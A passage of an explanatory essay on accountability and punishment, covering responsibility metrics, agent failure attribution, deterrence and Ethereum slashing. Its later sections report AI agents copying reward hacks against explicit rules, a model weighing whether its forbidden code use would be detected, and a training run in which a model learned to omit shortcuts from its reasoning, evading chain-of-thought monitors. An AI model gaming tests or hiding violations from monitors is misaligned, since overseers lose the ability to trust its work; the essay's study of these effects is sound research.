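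The second condition is hard to apply because someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise. For example, a hospital might let a doctor push through an exceptional request either alone or with the chief of medicine's approval. If the two conspire and use the approval route, a simple reading of the condition blames the doctor and clears the chief, even though both took part, because the doctor could have done it alone. Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by considering only alternative histories in which the hospital's trusted software takes the same path as it really did. Criminal law uses similar reasoning when one person poisons a victim and another shoots the victim before the poison works. The shooter is still treated as causing the death because, without the shooting, the victim would have died of poison rather than a gunshot.

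### Checking the judge

For each protocol, Künnemann and colleagues broke their definition down into 7 to 31 statements that existing protocol-analysis software can prove or refute. They used this method to verify Certificate Transparency and OCSP stapling, in which a website supplies recent proof that its certificate is still valid. In about five seconds, the software also found two mistakes in their first model of the hospital. One would have blamed a doctor who had followed the rules, and the other would have blamed two people for something that one could have done alone.

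Their most instructive case is Kroll's tax protocol, in which the authority commits to a secret policy in advance and publishes a cryptographic proof of each calculation. Kroll's informal analysis covered only how to catch a dishonest authority. A later analysis found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse an honest authority, so the protocol was unfair in Küsters's sense.

Künnemann and colleagues repaired Kroll's design by having both sides sign what they send, including a sealed version of the taxpayer's data, so that neither can later claim to have sent something else. The software took about two hours to prove that this version holds both sides accountable, and half an hour for another repair that stays closer to the original design. Anyone can act as the judge, including a journalist. But the judge sometimes needs an independent way to check whether the tax result was correct, because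 an authority with a defective log may still have calculated the right amount.

This first method required designers to list every party in advance. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) replaced the list with descriptions of each way to break the rule, leaving blanks for the culprits' names. This made it possible to analyse systems that anyone may join, including an electronic voting protocol.

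### Degrees of responsibility

Causation is harder to determine when more parties misbehave than the harm required. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a user asks three notaries whether a server's cryptographic key is genuine and trusts the majority. All three lie, and a thief gets the user's password. Two lies would have been enough, so Datta and colleagues find three alternative causes, each leaving out one notary's answer. Their causes also include the user and the server, because the theft could not have happened without them. Both did everything right, so finding that someone was a cause does not by itself establish that they are to blame.

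The traditional legal test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. None of the notaries caused the theft by that test, since the other two would have outvoted an honest one. Theories of actual causation, which deal with the causes of one particular event, avoid this result by letting the investigator change some of the other circumstances before applying the test. Each notary's lie then counts as a cause, because it would have been decisive if one of the other notaries had told the truth.

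Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned this idea into a number in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before a person's act becomes decisive, that person's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

Anyone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0. Each lying notary has a degree of 1/2.

Their best-known example is a vote among eleven people. At 6–5, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five others would have to switch before the vote stood at 6–5 and one more switch could reverse it, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. In general, k is half of one less than the winning margin:

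| Result | Others who must switch first (k) | Degree for each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 10–1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

The degrees measure how close each person came to deciding the matter, not each person's share of the total. They add up to 6 in a 6–5 vote and to a little under 2 in an 11–0 vote, so a court could not use them directly to divide up damages.

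Degrees of responsibility would also be a poor guide to punishment. In a unanimous board of 101 directors, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/51, so a director planning something terrible could lower their own degree by recruiting more supporters. The measure also doesn't take into account what people knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for that, the degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations they thought possible. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

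### Nissenbaum's four barriers

These calculations require somebody to know who did what. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons why, when a computer is involved, people often do not know this or avoid saying it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these reasons to machine learning.

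The barrier of many hands arises because many people contribute to a large program. In machine learning, some people choose the data, others define the task, and others train, test and monitor the model. They often start with another company's trained model, which has many contributors of its own. If a lending model is biased, the bias may have come from the data and grown when the developers chose between versions. Cooper and colleagues think that investigators can trace such harms, and they recommend audits at each stage instead of one at the end.

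"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when developers present errors as a fact of nature. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was for the software of 1996, because even a good model makes mistakes. If a model recognises skin cancer with 94% accuracy, its developers can describe each missed tumour as one of the expected 6% of errors, even though someone decided the model was accurate enough to use on patients. If accuracy later falls, the developers can blame that on a bug too.

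People can also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Developers who use machine learning have a new version of this excuse, because training involves chance. Changing the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a model detects tumours, and developers may treat the result as bad luck even though they chose the training procedure. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because only people and organisations can be accountable.

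Ownership without liability means that companies keep the rights to their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. They may refuse an outside audit by citing trade secrets, or blame the user, as has happened after crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for some harms, which would make whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, even if no one proves they were at fault.

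Better records mainly help with the problem of many hands. An investigator with a complete history of a model can find out who chose the data, but a company can still refuse liability that its contract disclaims. The other barriers depend largely on which excuses people accept, and this can change. For example, many researchers treated unfair results from machine learning as a fault and developed training methods to reduce them. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have dismissed these results as an unavoidable feature of the technology.

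### Which agent made the mistake?

Teams of AI agents recreate the problem of many hands inside a single program. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 such teams to test whether language models can identify the agent responsible. Its benchmark, Who&When, defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the cases and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

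The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step. The first figure is better than chance but less impressive than it looks. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the cases from a hand-built team but found the right step in only 7%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and traces their effects to the final answer. In one case, an agent retrieved a list of popular films, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing it with another list, and the agents reported five shared films instead of six. *DeFA* correctly attributed the error to the comparison rather than the retrieval or the final answer.

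Who&When's successor, Who&When Pro, avoids the experts' uncertainty by planting the errors. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, its makers inserted a mistake into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. Deng and colleagues tested their program on both benchmarks, alongside a simple judge that reads the whole log at once. These are the results with the language model GLM-5.2:

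| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Simple judge | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text cases) | Simple judge | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text cases) | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

With the same model, the simple judge found the right step almost four times as often on the newer benchmark. Planted mistakes may stand out more than natural ones, and some of the experts' labels on the older benchmark may be wrong. Who&When Pro also accepts more than one answer in some cases. An investigator of a real accident should therefore expect a success rate well below 80%. Single-agent cases are even easier, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out because programs already get nearly all of them right.

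*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a program may score well just by learning the positions where labelled mistakes usually occur. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone. It also cites studies arguing that many failures have no single decisive step.

### Testing a cause by rerunning the case

A more basic objection is that reading a log is not enough to establish a cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes that investigators return the agent to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and run the agent again. The paper cites an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt began from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.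 The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures. Someone reading only the log of a later repair might have blamed the agent that made it.

Restoring a program to an earlier saved state does not always reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations from a test in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each several times. The restored copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved files had left out the program's place in its sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final grade never changed, so it is unclear how often such differences would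 alter a verdict.

### More than one culprit, or none

Who&When asks for one culprit, which is wrong when responsibility is shared and unfair when nobody is to blame. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a program that can report either. It works in five steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on.
2. After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
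3. It grades the remaining ones with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.
4. It reruns the incident without each suspected cause to check that the risk falls.
5. It reports separately whether each agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether its conduct made a difference.

With this separation, the program could report that the pilot in *Flight* breached a duty but did not cause the dive.

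Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of agents solving school maths problems. In 95 to 98% of the failures they examined, the solver that made a mistake shared responsibility with the agent that should have combined the answers properly. They measured responsibility error, the gap between a verdict and the correct degrees of responsibility. An ordinary AI judge, which named only one agent, had an error of 0.589. Audita reduced this to 0.159 without seeing the correct answers to the problems. The best rival method scored 0.223, so grading responsibility, rather than naming one agent, accounts for much of the improvement.

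More worryingly, in 300 simulated robot accidents with no culprit, the AI judges named someone every time, although their instructions offered "none" as an answer, while Audita blamed nobody. In another set, a machine hit a maintenance worker because nobody had ordered it to stop. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the agent that had failed to give the order as a suspect. By Küsters's standard, such judges are badly unfair, and no company should discipline anyone based only on their verdicts.

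Audita made no errors on its main set of simulated accidents, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the correct answers follow from the same definition of responsibility that the program calculates. The verdict also depends largely on the list of duties, which people must decide. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

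Audita also has to avoid blaming agents that an attacker has framed. An attacker can program one agent to do harm when it receives a particular harmless message from a colleague, and not otherwise, which makes the colleague a genuine cause. Du and Chen tried this attack and a related one in 600 incidents. Audita reported the framed colleague as involved but not culpable every time, because the colleague had breached no duty.

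They also prove a limit on completeness. Where agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on recorded conduct can both clear everyone who followed the rules and convict everyone whose wrong answer caused harm. Audita is designed for fairness, so it clears everyone who followed the rules. That seems right when a verdict may lead to a penalty, but it leaves some victims with no one to blame.

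The program must rerun incidents exactly, which is rarely possible with commercial models. Its running time also doubles with each additional suspect. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a simplified version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly worse than ordinary judges using the same model.

### Did the agent mean to do it?

People can cause harm deliberately, carelessly or by accident. Early AI programs often had explicit goals that an investigator could read in the code, but programs that learn their behaviour usually don't. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes assessing intent by comparing what the agent did with the most and least harmful things it could have done.

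Let P be the probability of the harmful event given the agent's way of behaving. Pmax and Pmin are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable way of behaving could produce. The intention quotient is

ρ = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The quotient is 1 if the agent did everything it could to bring the event about, and 0 if it did everything it could to prevent it. The difference Pmax − Pmin is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent's choices could change the probability of the event. Suppose the probability of a collision is 10% with the most careful driving, 60% with the most dangerous driving, and 50% with the car's program. The quotient is (50 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.8, and the scope of agency is 0.5.

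The researchers applied the test to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking its view. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of agency of at least 0.5 for evidence of intention. The car's quotient was 0.73, and its scope of agency was only 0.18 because little it could have done would have changed the outcome. The test was therefore inconclusive.

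They then varied the ice, the view and the pedestrian's caution, and averaged the results. After 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, which they took as evidence of intention. A second driving program scored about 0.53 and was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. A third scored 0.14, which they took as evidence that it had not intended to hit anyone. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) keeps this method of generating more scenarios when the original is inconclusive.

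The test cannot reliably distinguish a goal from a side effect. A car whose only goal is to arrive quickly might get a high quotient, because speed also makes collisions more likely. Cano Córdoba and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding needlessly slow driving from the comparison, but they concede that the test's evidence is incomplete because it does not show what the agent believed. A high quotient is a good reason to investigate how the manufacturer trained the car, but it is not enough to conclude that the car's goal was to hit someone.

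The method is also difficult to apply outside a simulation, because the investigator needs a model of everything relevant to the accident. Even the simple street crossing required about 120,000 possible states. Nobody has such a model for an agent that browses the web and sends emails. The method considers one agent at a time, so it does not address harm that a group caused without any member intending it.

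### The strike on a school in Minab

Responsibility can be hard to divide outside a laboratory, as the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows. According to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), Palantir's military targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

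Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026).

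If the press reports are right, the degree of responsibility depends on whether correcting a single failure would have prevented the strike. If up-to-date intelligence would have kept the school off the target list, and heeding the warnings would also have stopped the strike, then whoever was responsible for either failure has a degree of 1, however many others contributed. But if an officer had both an outdated report and a mistaken AI recommendation, and would have acted on either alone, correcting one would not have saved the school, so each has a degree of 1/2. The published accounts do not establish which description is closer to the truth.

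The public statements do not establish who was responsible either. Blaming "AI" can hide the people who chose to rely on it, as Nissenbaum warned. But a human's final decision does not clear those who supplied the information, particularly if that person had little time to check it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every minute and a half, although several teams may have worked in parallel. Outsiders cannot easily assess Palantir's statement while the Pentagon's findings are secret, and Anthropic can neither explain nor rule out a contribution it does not know about. To assign responsibility, investigators would need to establish how old the intelligence was, who received the warnings, what Maven recommended, and what the person who approved the strike did to check it.

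## What consequences follow, and whether they deter

After a finding of blame, a violator may lose money, a job or an account, or may lose nothing. A system's rules can also leave violators worse off without any finding. In 2011, Feigenbaum and colleagues defined this as automatic punishment, in which the violation itself causes the loss, and distinguished it from mediated punishment, in which a later act, such as a fine, causes the loss.

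### Automatic punishment in an auction

Let T be the sequence of events so far, e the violation, and u the violator's eventual payoff. The violation brings automatic punishment if

E[u | T, then e] < E[u | T, then anything but e]

where E is the expected value, an average over everything that might happen next, weighted by probability.

The standard example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The policy is that everyone should bid what the item is really worth to them. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder with one rival, whose four possible bids are equally likely:

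| Rival's bid | Payoff from an honest bid of $100 | Payoff from bidding $120 | Payoff from bidding $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $110 | $0 | −$10 | $0 |
| $130 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $10 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder, and the winner of the auction pays the second-highest bid. Bidding $120 changes the result only when the rival bids between $100 and $120, and the bidder then pays more than the painting is worth to them. Bidding $80 changes the result only when the rival bids between $80 and $100, and the bidder then misses the chance to buy the painting for less than it is worth to them. The auctioneer never learns what the painting is worth to anyone, so nobody can tell that a bid was dishonest.

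The loss depends on what the bidder wants. Someone who enjoys making a rival pay more might bid $120, because a rival who wins with a $130 bid then pays $120 instead of $100.

### Bob's stolen book

Feigenbaum and colleagues explain mediated punishment with an example. Bob steals a rare book from a shop and later crashes his car into his mailbox. He sells the book for $5,000 to Alice, who doesn't know it is stolen, and then wins $10,000 in a lottery. The question is how large a fine must be to punish Bob for the theft.

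If we compared Bob's wealth after the fine with his wealth before the theft, a $14,000 fine might not count, because the lottery would still leave him slightly richer. If we compared it with his wealth just before the fine, even $1 would count. The definition instead removes the theft and everything that resulted from it. Alice's payment disappears, but the crash and the lottery win stay, because they would have happened anyway. Leaving out the car repairs, which are the same in every case, gives:

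| | No theft | Theft, no fine | Theft, $4,000 fine | Theft, $6,000 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the book | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Lottery | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fine | $0 | $0 | −$4,000 | −$6,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $15,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 |

Only a fine above $5,000 leaves Bob worse off than if he had never stolen the book.

The fine must also result from the violation. Suppose someone fined Bob $25,000 every time Alice bought a book from the shop. He would lose far more than he gained from the theft, but he would be fined whether or not he stole anything, so the fines would give him no reason to be honest. Similarly, if Bob steals a car a year later and goes to prison for five years, that sentence does not punish the earlier theft.

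More precisely, the cause has to be Bob's breaking a rule, not just his taking the book. If he strained his back carrying the stolen book out of the shop, the injury would not count, because carrying a book he had paid for would have hurt him too. The 2011 paper leaves open whether the cause should sometimes be a finding, such as a jury's verdict, instead of the violation itself. The distinction matters if the police planted evidence on Bob without realising he was guilty, because his conviction would then result from a verdict but not from the theft.

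### Punishment on average

A penalty can count as punishment under these definitions and still fail to deter some people. In one of the 2011 paper's examples, potential violators come in two types, and only they know which type they are. With a share q = 0.2 of the rarer type, and a gain of 3 for that type, the payoffs are:

| | Common type (80%) | Rarer type (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rule | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
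| Breaks the rule | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

Breaking the rule yields less on average than obeying it, so this case meets the definition of automatic punishment. It would do so for any gain below (1 − q)/q, which is 4. But people of the rarer type know they will get 3 by breaking the rule and nothing by obeying it, so they will break it.

This is a serious gap for computer security, where the rarer type may be the only one worth worrying about. Most doctors don't want to read a stranger's file, so the average doctor's payoff is a poor predictor of what a doctor with a grudge will do.

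Feigenbaum and colleagues also offer a version based on typical people instead of averages. They imagine that a three-year sentence and restitution would deter most people from theft, while a minority would need the prospect of ten years, a few borderline sociopaths would need a life sentence, and a tiny group would steal regardless. If that last group minded prison little enough and valued stealing enough, it could shift the average so far that three years in prison would no longer count as punishment for anyone. Considering only typical people avoids this absurd result, but it ignores unusual people, however much they stand to gain. The paper suggests that laws with harsher sentences for a third conviction respond to this problem, since the usual penalty has not deterred repeat offenders.

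### How large the penalty must be

For someone who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the condition for deterrence is

pF > g

where p is the probability of punishment, F is its size, and g is the gain from the violation. A $6,000 fine punishes Bob, but if courts convict only one book thief in ten, the theft costs him $600 on average and earns him $5,000. The fine would have to exceed $50,000 to deter him.

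The same calculation applies to break-glass access. If a newspaper offers a doctor $4,000 for a celebrity's file and auditors catch 5% of false emergencies, the doctor must consider the penalty worse than losing $80,000. If they catch 40%, it only has to be worse than losing $10,000. Deterrence depends on how likely the doctor thinks getting caught is, so audits deter only if doctors know about them.

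Mistakes by auditors weaken deterrence. Suppose they punish 10% of doctors who invent an emergency, but also 4% of those who had a real one. A $10,000 penalty then costs a dishonest doctor $1,000 on average and an honest one $400. Dishonesty adds only $600 to the expected loss, so the effective probability in the formula is the difference between the two rates, 6%.

### Audit games

The condition suggests two ways to improve deterrence, more inspections or harsher penalties, and both have drawbacks. In 2013, Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues introduced the audit game, a model for choosing the levels of inspection and punishment together. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, it extends an older kind of model in which a defender decides what to protect and an attacker decides what to attack. The audit game adds punishment that also burdens the defender. This work led to an efficient algorithm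 for finding a nearly optimal audit strategy.

The defender moves first, by settling on an inspection rate for each kind of target and a penalty. The attacker knows these rates but not which cases the defender will inspect, and picks the most profitable target. For example, suppose a hospital logs emergency access to 100 celebrity files and 100 ordinary files each month. A dishonest doctor could gain $4,000 from a celebrity's file and $1,000 from an ordinary one, and every inspection of a false emergency exposes it. The penalty needed to deter both depends on how the hospital divides its inspections:

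| Inspections per month | Celebrity files | Ordinary files | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, divided evenly | 25 | 25 | $16,000 |
| 50, weighted by the doctor's gain | 40 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 100, weighted by the doctor's gain | 80 | 20 | $5,000 |

Moving 15 inspections to the celebrity files reduces the necessary penalty by more than a third at no cost. Doubling the inspections then halves what remains, but the hospital has to pay the auditors. This may be worthwhile, because a heavy penalty may make doctors hesitate in real emergencies and does more harm when auditors get a case wrong.

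Full deterrence is sometimes impossible. If the law capped the penalty at $8,000, the hospital would need all 50 inspections to protect the celebrity files and would have none left for other patients' files. It would then have to decide which breaches do more harm. The most harmful breaches may not be the most profitable ones, since an ordinary patient can suffer as much from exposure as a famous one.

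The model relies on information that a hospital can't always estimate. A hospital can guess what a newspaper would pay, but not how much a doctor would value reading an ex-spouse's file. The model also assumes that doctors weigh the risks, and people who act out of anger or curiosity often don't.

### Expulsion, deposits and fines

The size of a penalty also depends on its form. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe expulsion as a qualitative punishment, in contrast to quantitative ones that take away money or points. For comparison with a violator's gain, however, expulsion also has a value, which is whatever the person would have earned or enjoyed by staying:

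| Consequence | Size of the loss | What it requires | Whom it fails to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | The value of staying in the system | A way to stop the violator from returning | Newcomers, and people about to leave |
| Loss of a deposit | At most the deposit | Participants who can lock up money in advance | Anyone who can gain more than the deposit |
| Fine | At most what the violator can pay | A known violator whom an authority can reach | Anonymous or bankrupt violators |

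An online seller who expects to make another $2,000 on a marketplace has little reason to pass up a $5,000 fraud if the worst outcome is a closed account. A $5,000 deposit would help, but only if the marketplace was certain to catch the fraud. At a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be more than $10,000, which many honest sellers could not afford. A fine takes no money from honest sellers, but someone has to find the fraudster and collect it.

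Small charges can work without an authority. Lampson proposed reducing spam by having unknown senders attach a kind of postage to each email. A recipient who considered the message spam could click a link that made the sender give a dollar to charity, without needing to know who the sender was. A mailing that earned $20,000 would lose money if 30,000 recipients clicked, but would still make $15,000 if only 5,000 did. The charge therefore discourages spam that annoys many people and earns little, but not spam that is very profitable.

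A system that cannot identify a violator could penalise everyone. Feigenbaum and colleagues concede that this may deter violations, but point out that most people would not call it accountability. The practical problem is that in a large group, the penalty has to be large for every member, including the innocent, because a violator bears only a small part of the total loss but may keep the whole gain.

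### Slashing on Ethereum

The blockchain Ethereum uses deposits on a large scale. Xu recounts that it originally relied on computational work for security and later replaced this with money that participants put at risk. Participants run validators, which are programs that propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, and deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency, for each validator.

A validator loses part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing, if it does any of the following:

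- It signs two different blocks for the same position in the chain.
- It casts two different votes in the same round.
- It casts a vote that spans an earlier one, which could help to rewrite history.

Each of these violations leaves a pair of signed messages that a validator following the rules would never produce, so the evidence is conclusive and nobody has to judge motives. When another participant submits the pair, the network deducts the penalty and removes the validator. Under the 2011 definitions this is mediated punishment, because the loss occurs only after someone reports the violation, though people often call it automatic.

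The immediate penalty is small. Since an upgrade in May 2025 it has been 1/4096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ether for a deposit of 32, compared with 1 ether before. About 18 days later comes a second penalty, which depends on how many others broke the rules at around the same time. It takes three times the share of all deposited ether that belonged to slashed validators over about 36 days:

| Share of deposited ether slashed | Second penalty on a deposit of 32 ether |
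|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 0.01 ether |
| 1% | 0.96 ether |
| 10% | 9.6 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether |

Ethereum penalizes a validator more for signing twice when many others do the same. One validator that signs twice has probably made a mistake and can do little harm, while an attack on the network requires many validators to act together. An attacker who recruits others therefore increases everyone's penalty, including their own. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility has the opposite effect, since it falls as more people join in.

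Between December 2020 and September 2025, the network slashed fewer than 500 of its more than one million validators, including 39 in the final month. Most known cases resulted from operators accidentally running the same validator on two machines, so the penalty has mainly fallen on careless people. The low total is consistent with strong deterrence, but it would also be low if hardly anyone wanted to attack the network, or if the standard software stopped most validators from signing twice. Counting penalties cannot distinguish these explanations because the count excludes deterred violations.

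### Is silent punishment accountability?

Mulgan, who defines accountability as having to explain oneself to some authority, would probably deny that slashing holds anyone accountable, because the operator of a slashed validator has no chance to explain what went wrong. Others who share this view add that a public accounting is valuable in itself, because everyone learns what the violation was and what followed from it. On this view, punishment without an explanation may be useful, but only as a deterrent.

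Mulgan is less certain that penalties belong in the core of accountability. They go beyond giving an account, but calling someone to account seems incomplete if nobody then puts things right. For Mulgan, questioning a doctor at an inquiry might therefore count as accountability even if no penalty follows, but a large fine without a hearing would not.

Feigenbaum and colleagues accept the name "deterrence" for the general idea, since they want techniques that complement prevention, whatever the name. This is a good answer about terminology, but the hearing that Mulgan describes also serves the practical purpose of catching mistakes. An auction can do without a hearing because there is no verdict that could be wrong. Ethereum can nearly do without one because its evidence is so clear, although it treats an honest accident like any other violation. In a hospital, the evidence is often ambiguous,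 and a doctor's explanation may be the only way to learn that the emergency was real. Skipping the hearing would punish more innocent doctors, which is unfair and, as the 10% and 4% example shows, weakens the penalty as a deterrent.

### What punishment means for an AI model

Under the 2011 framework, a violator must be capable of being better or worse off, but need not be human. An AI model owns nothing, and it is unclear whether anything is good or bad for it. Developers can still attach consequences to its behaviour in two main ways.

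The first is during training, when developers give a model a lower score for unwanted behaviour and adjust the model to make that behaviour less likely. This resembles a fine, but a fine changes people's incentives without changing the people, whereas training changes the model itself. So retraining a model after an incident repairs it rather than deterring it.

The other way is to tell a finished model that someone will check its work or penalise violations. This is closer to deterrence, because the model stays the same and only its expectations change. Examples OpenAI published suggest that this can have some effect. In one, a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no penalty for using code and considered whether anyone could find out. It then wrote that "they will see I executed code" and concluded that it had better comply.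 The prospect of discovery apparently sufficed without any penalty. This is only one transcript, though, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its behaviour.

### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to what happens to other agents' violations. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could fail the test honestly, report the problem, or cheat. The 17 experiments covered about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

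In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
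| A cheat that, in nearly every case, an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. The note about the audit had some effect, but it mentioned both a reversal and a penalty, so we cannot tell how much the penalty contributed.

These results count against the idea that agents will learn from each other's punishment. They are less surprising given that, in most of the experiments, cheating was the only way to have work accepted. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests and rejected everything else, including honest solutions. In the formula's terms, the violation brought a gain and no penalty. Agents became more likely to cheat even when they saw only honest teammates fail. After seeing six failures, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty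 record.

Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. When told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such message. The record also gives agents a working method, which would explain why many copy a cheat even when it is labeled "rejected". This complicates accountability, because agents can learn how to commit violations from a log meant to expose them. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help. The system could keep them in a separate log for auditors.

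Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection did, provided they came early. When an honest agent sent a chat message pointing out the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell to 20% if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat. After an acceptance, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

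Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat most may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

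### A penalty that hid the violations

Punishment during training can also go wrong by removing the evidence of a violation instead of the violation. In one of its training runs, for example, Google discovered that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. The model's reasoning left out 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number left out of the reasoning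 roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in cheating, which may have happened for other reasons as training went on.

The model can learn to leave a shortcut out of its reasoning without deciding to hide it. Training reinforces whatever earns a better score, and if a penalty depends on what the reasoning contains, the model can score better either by avoiding the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Similarly, a hospital that penalised doctors for how their excuses sounded, rather than for declaring false emergencies, would soon have a log full of convincing excuses.

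The loss matters because written reasoning is often the best evidence available. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read an agent's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. According to Vaid, when researchers made such a monitor part of the training score, agents under strong pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

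Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave the accident as an example of why. That precaution may not be enough. Vaid cites another study in which concealment developed even though the penalty covered only a model's final actions, and then spread to unfamiliar tasks. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some of their monitoring out of training, so the model never gets a better score for evading it.

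### Deterring the people behind a model

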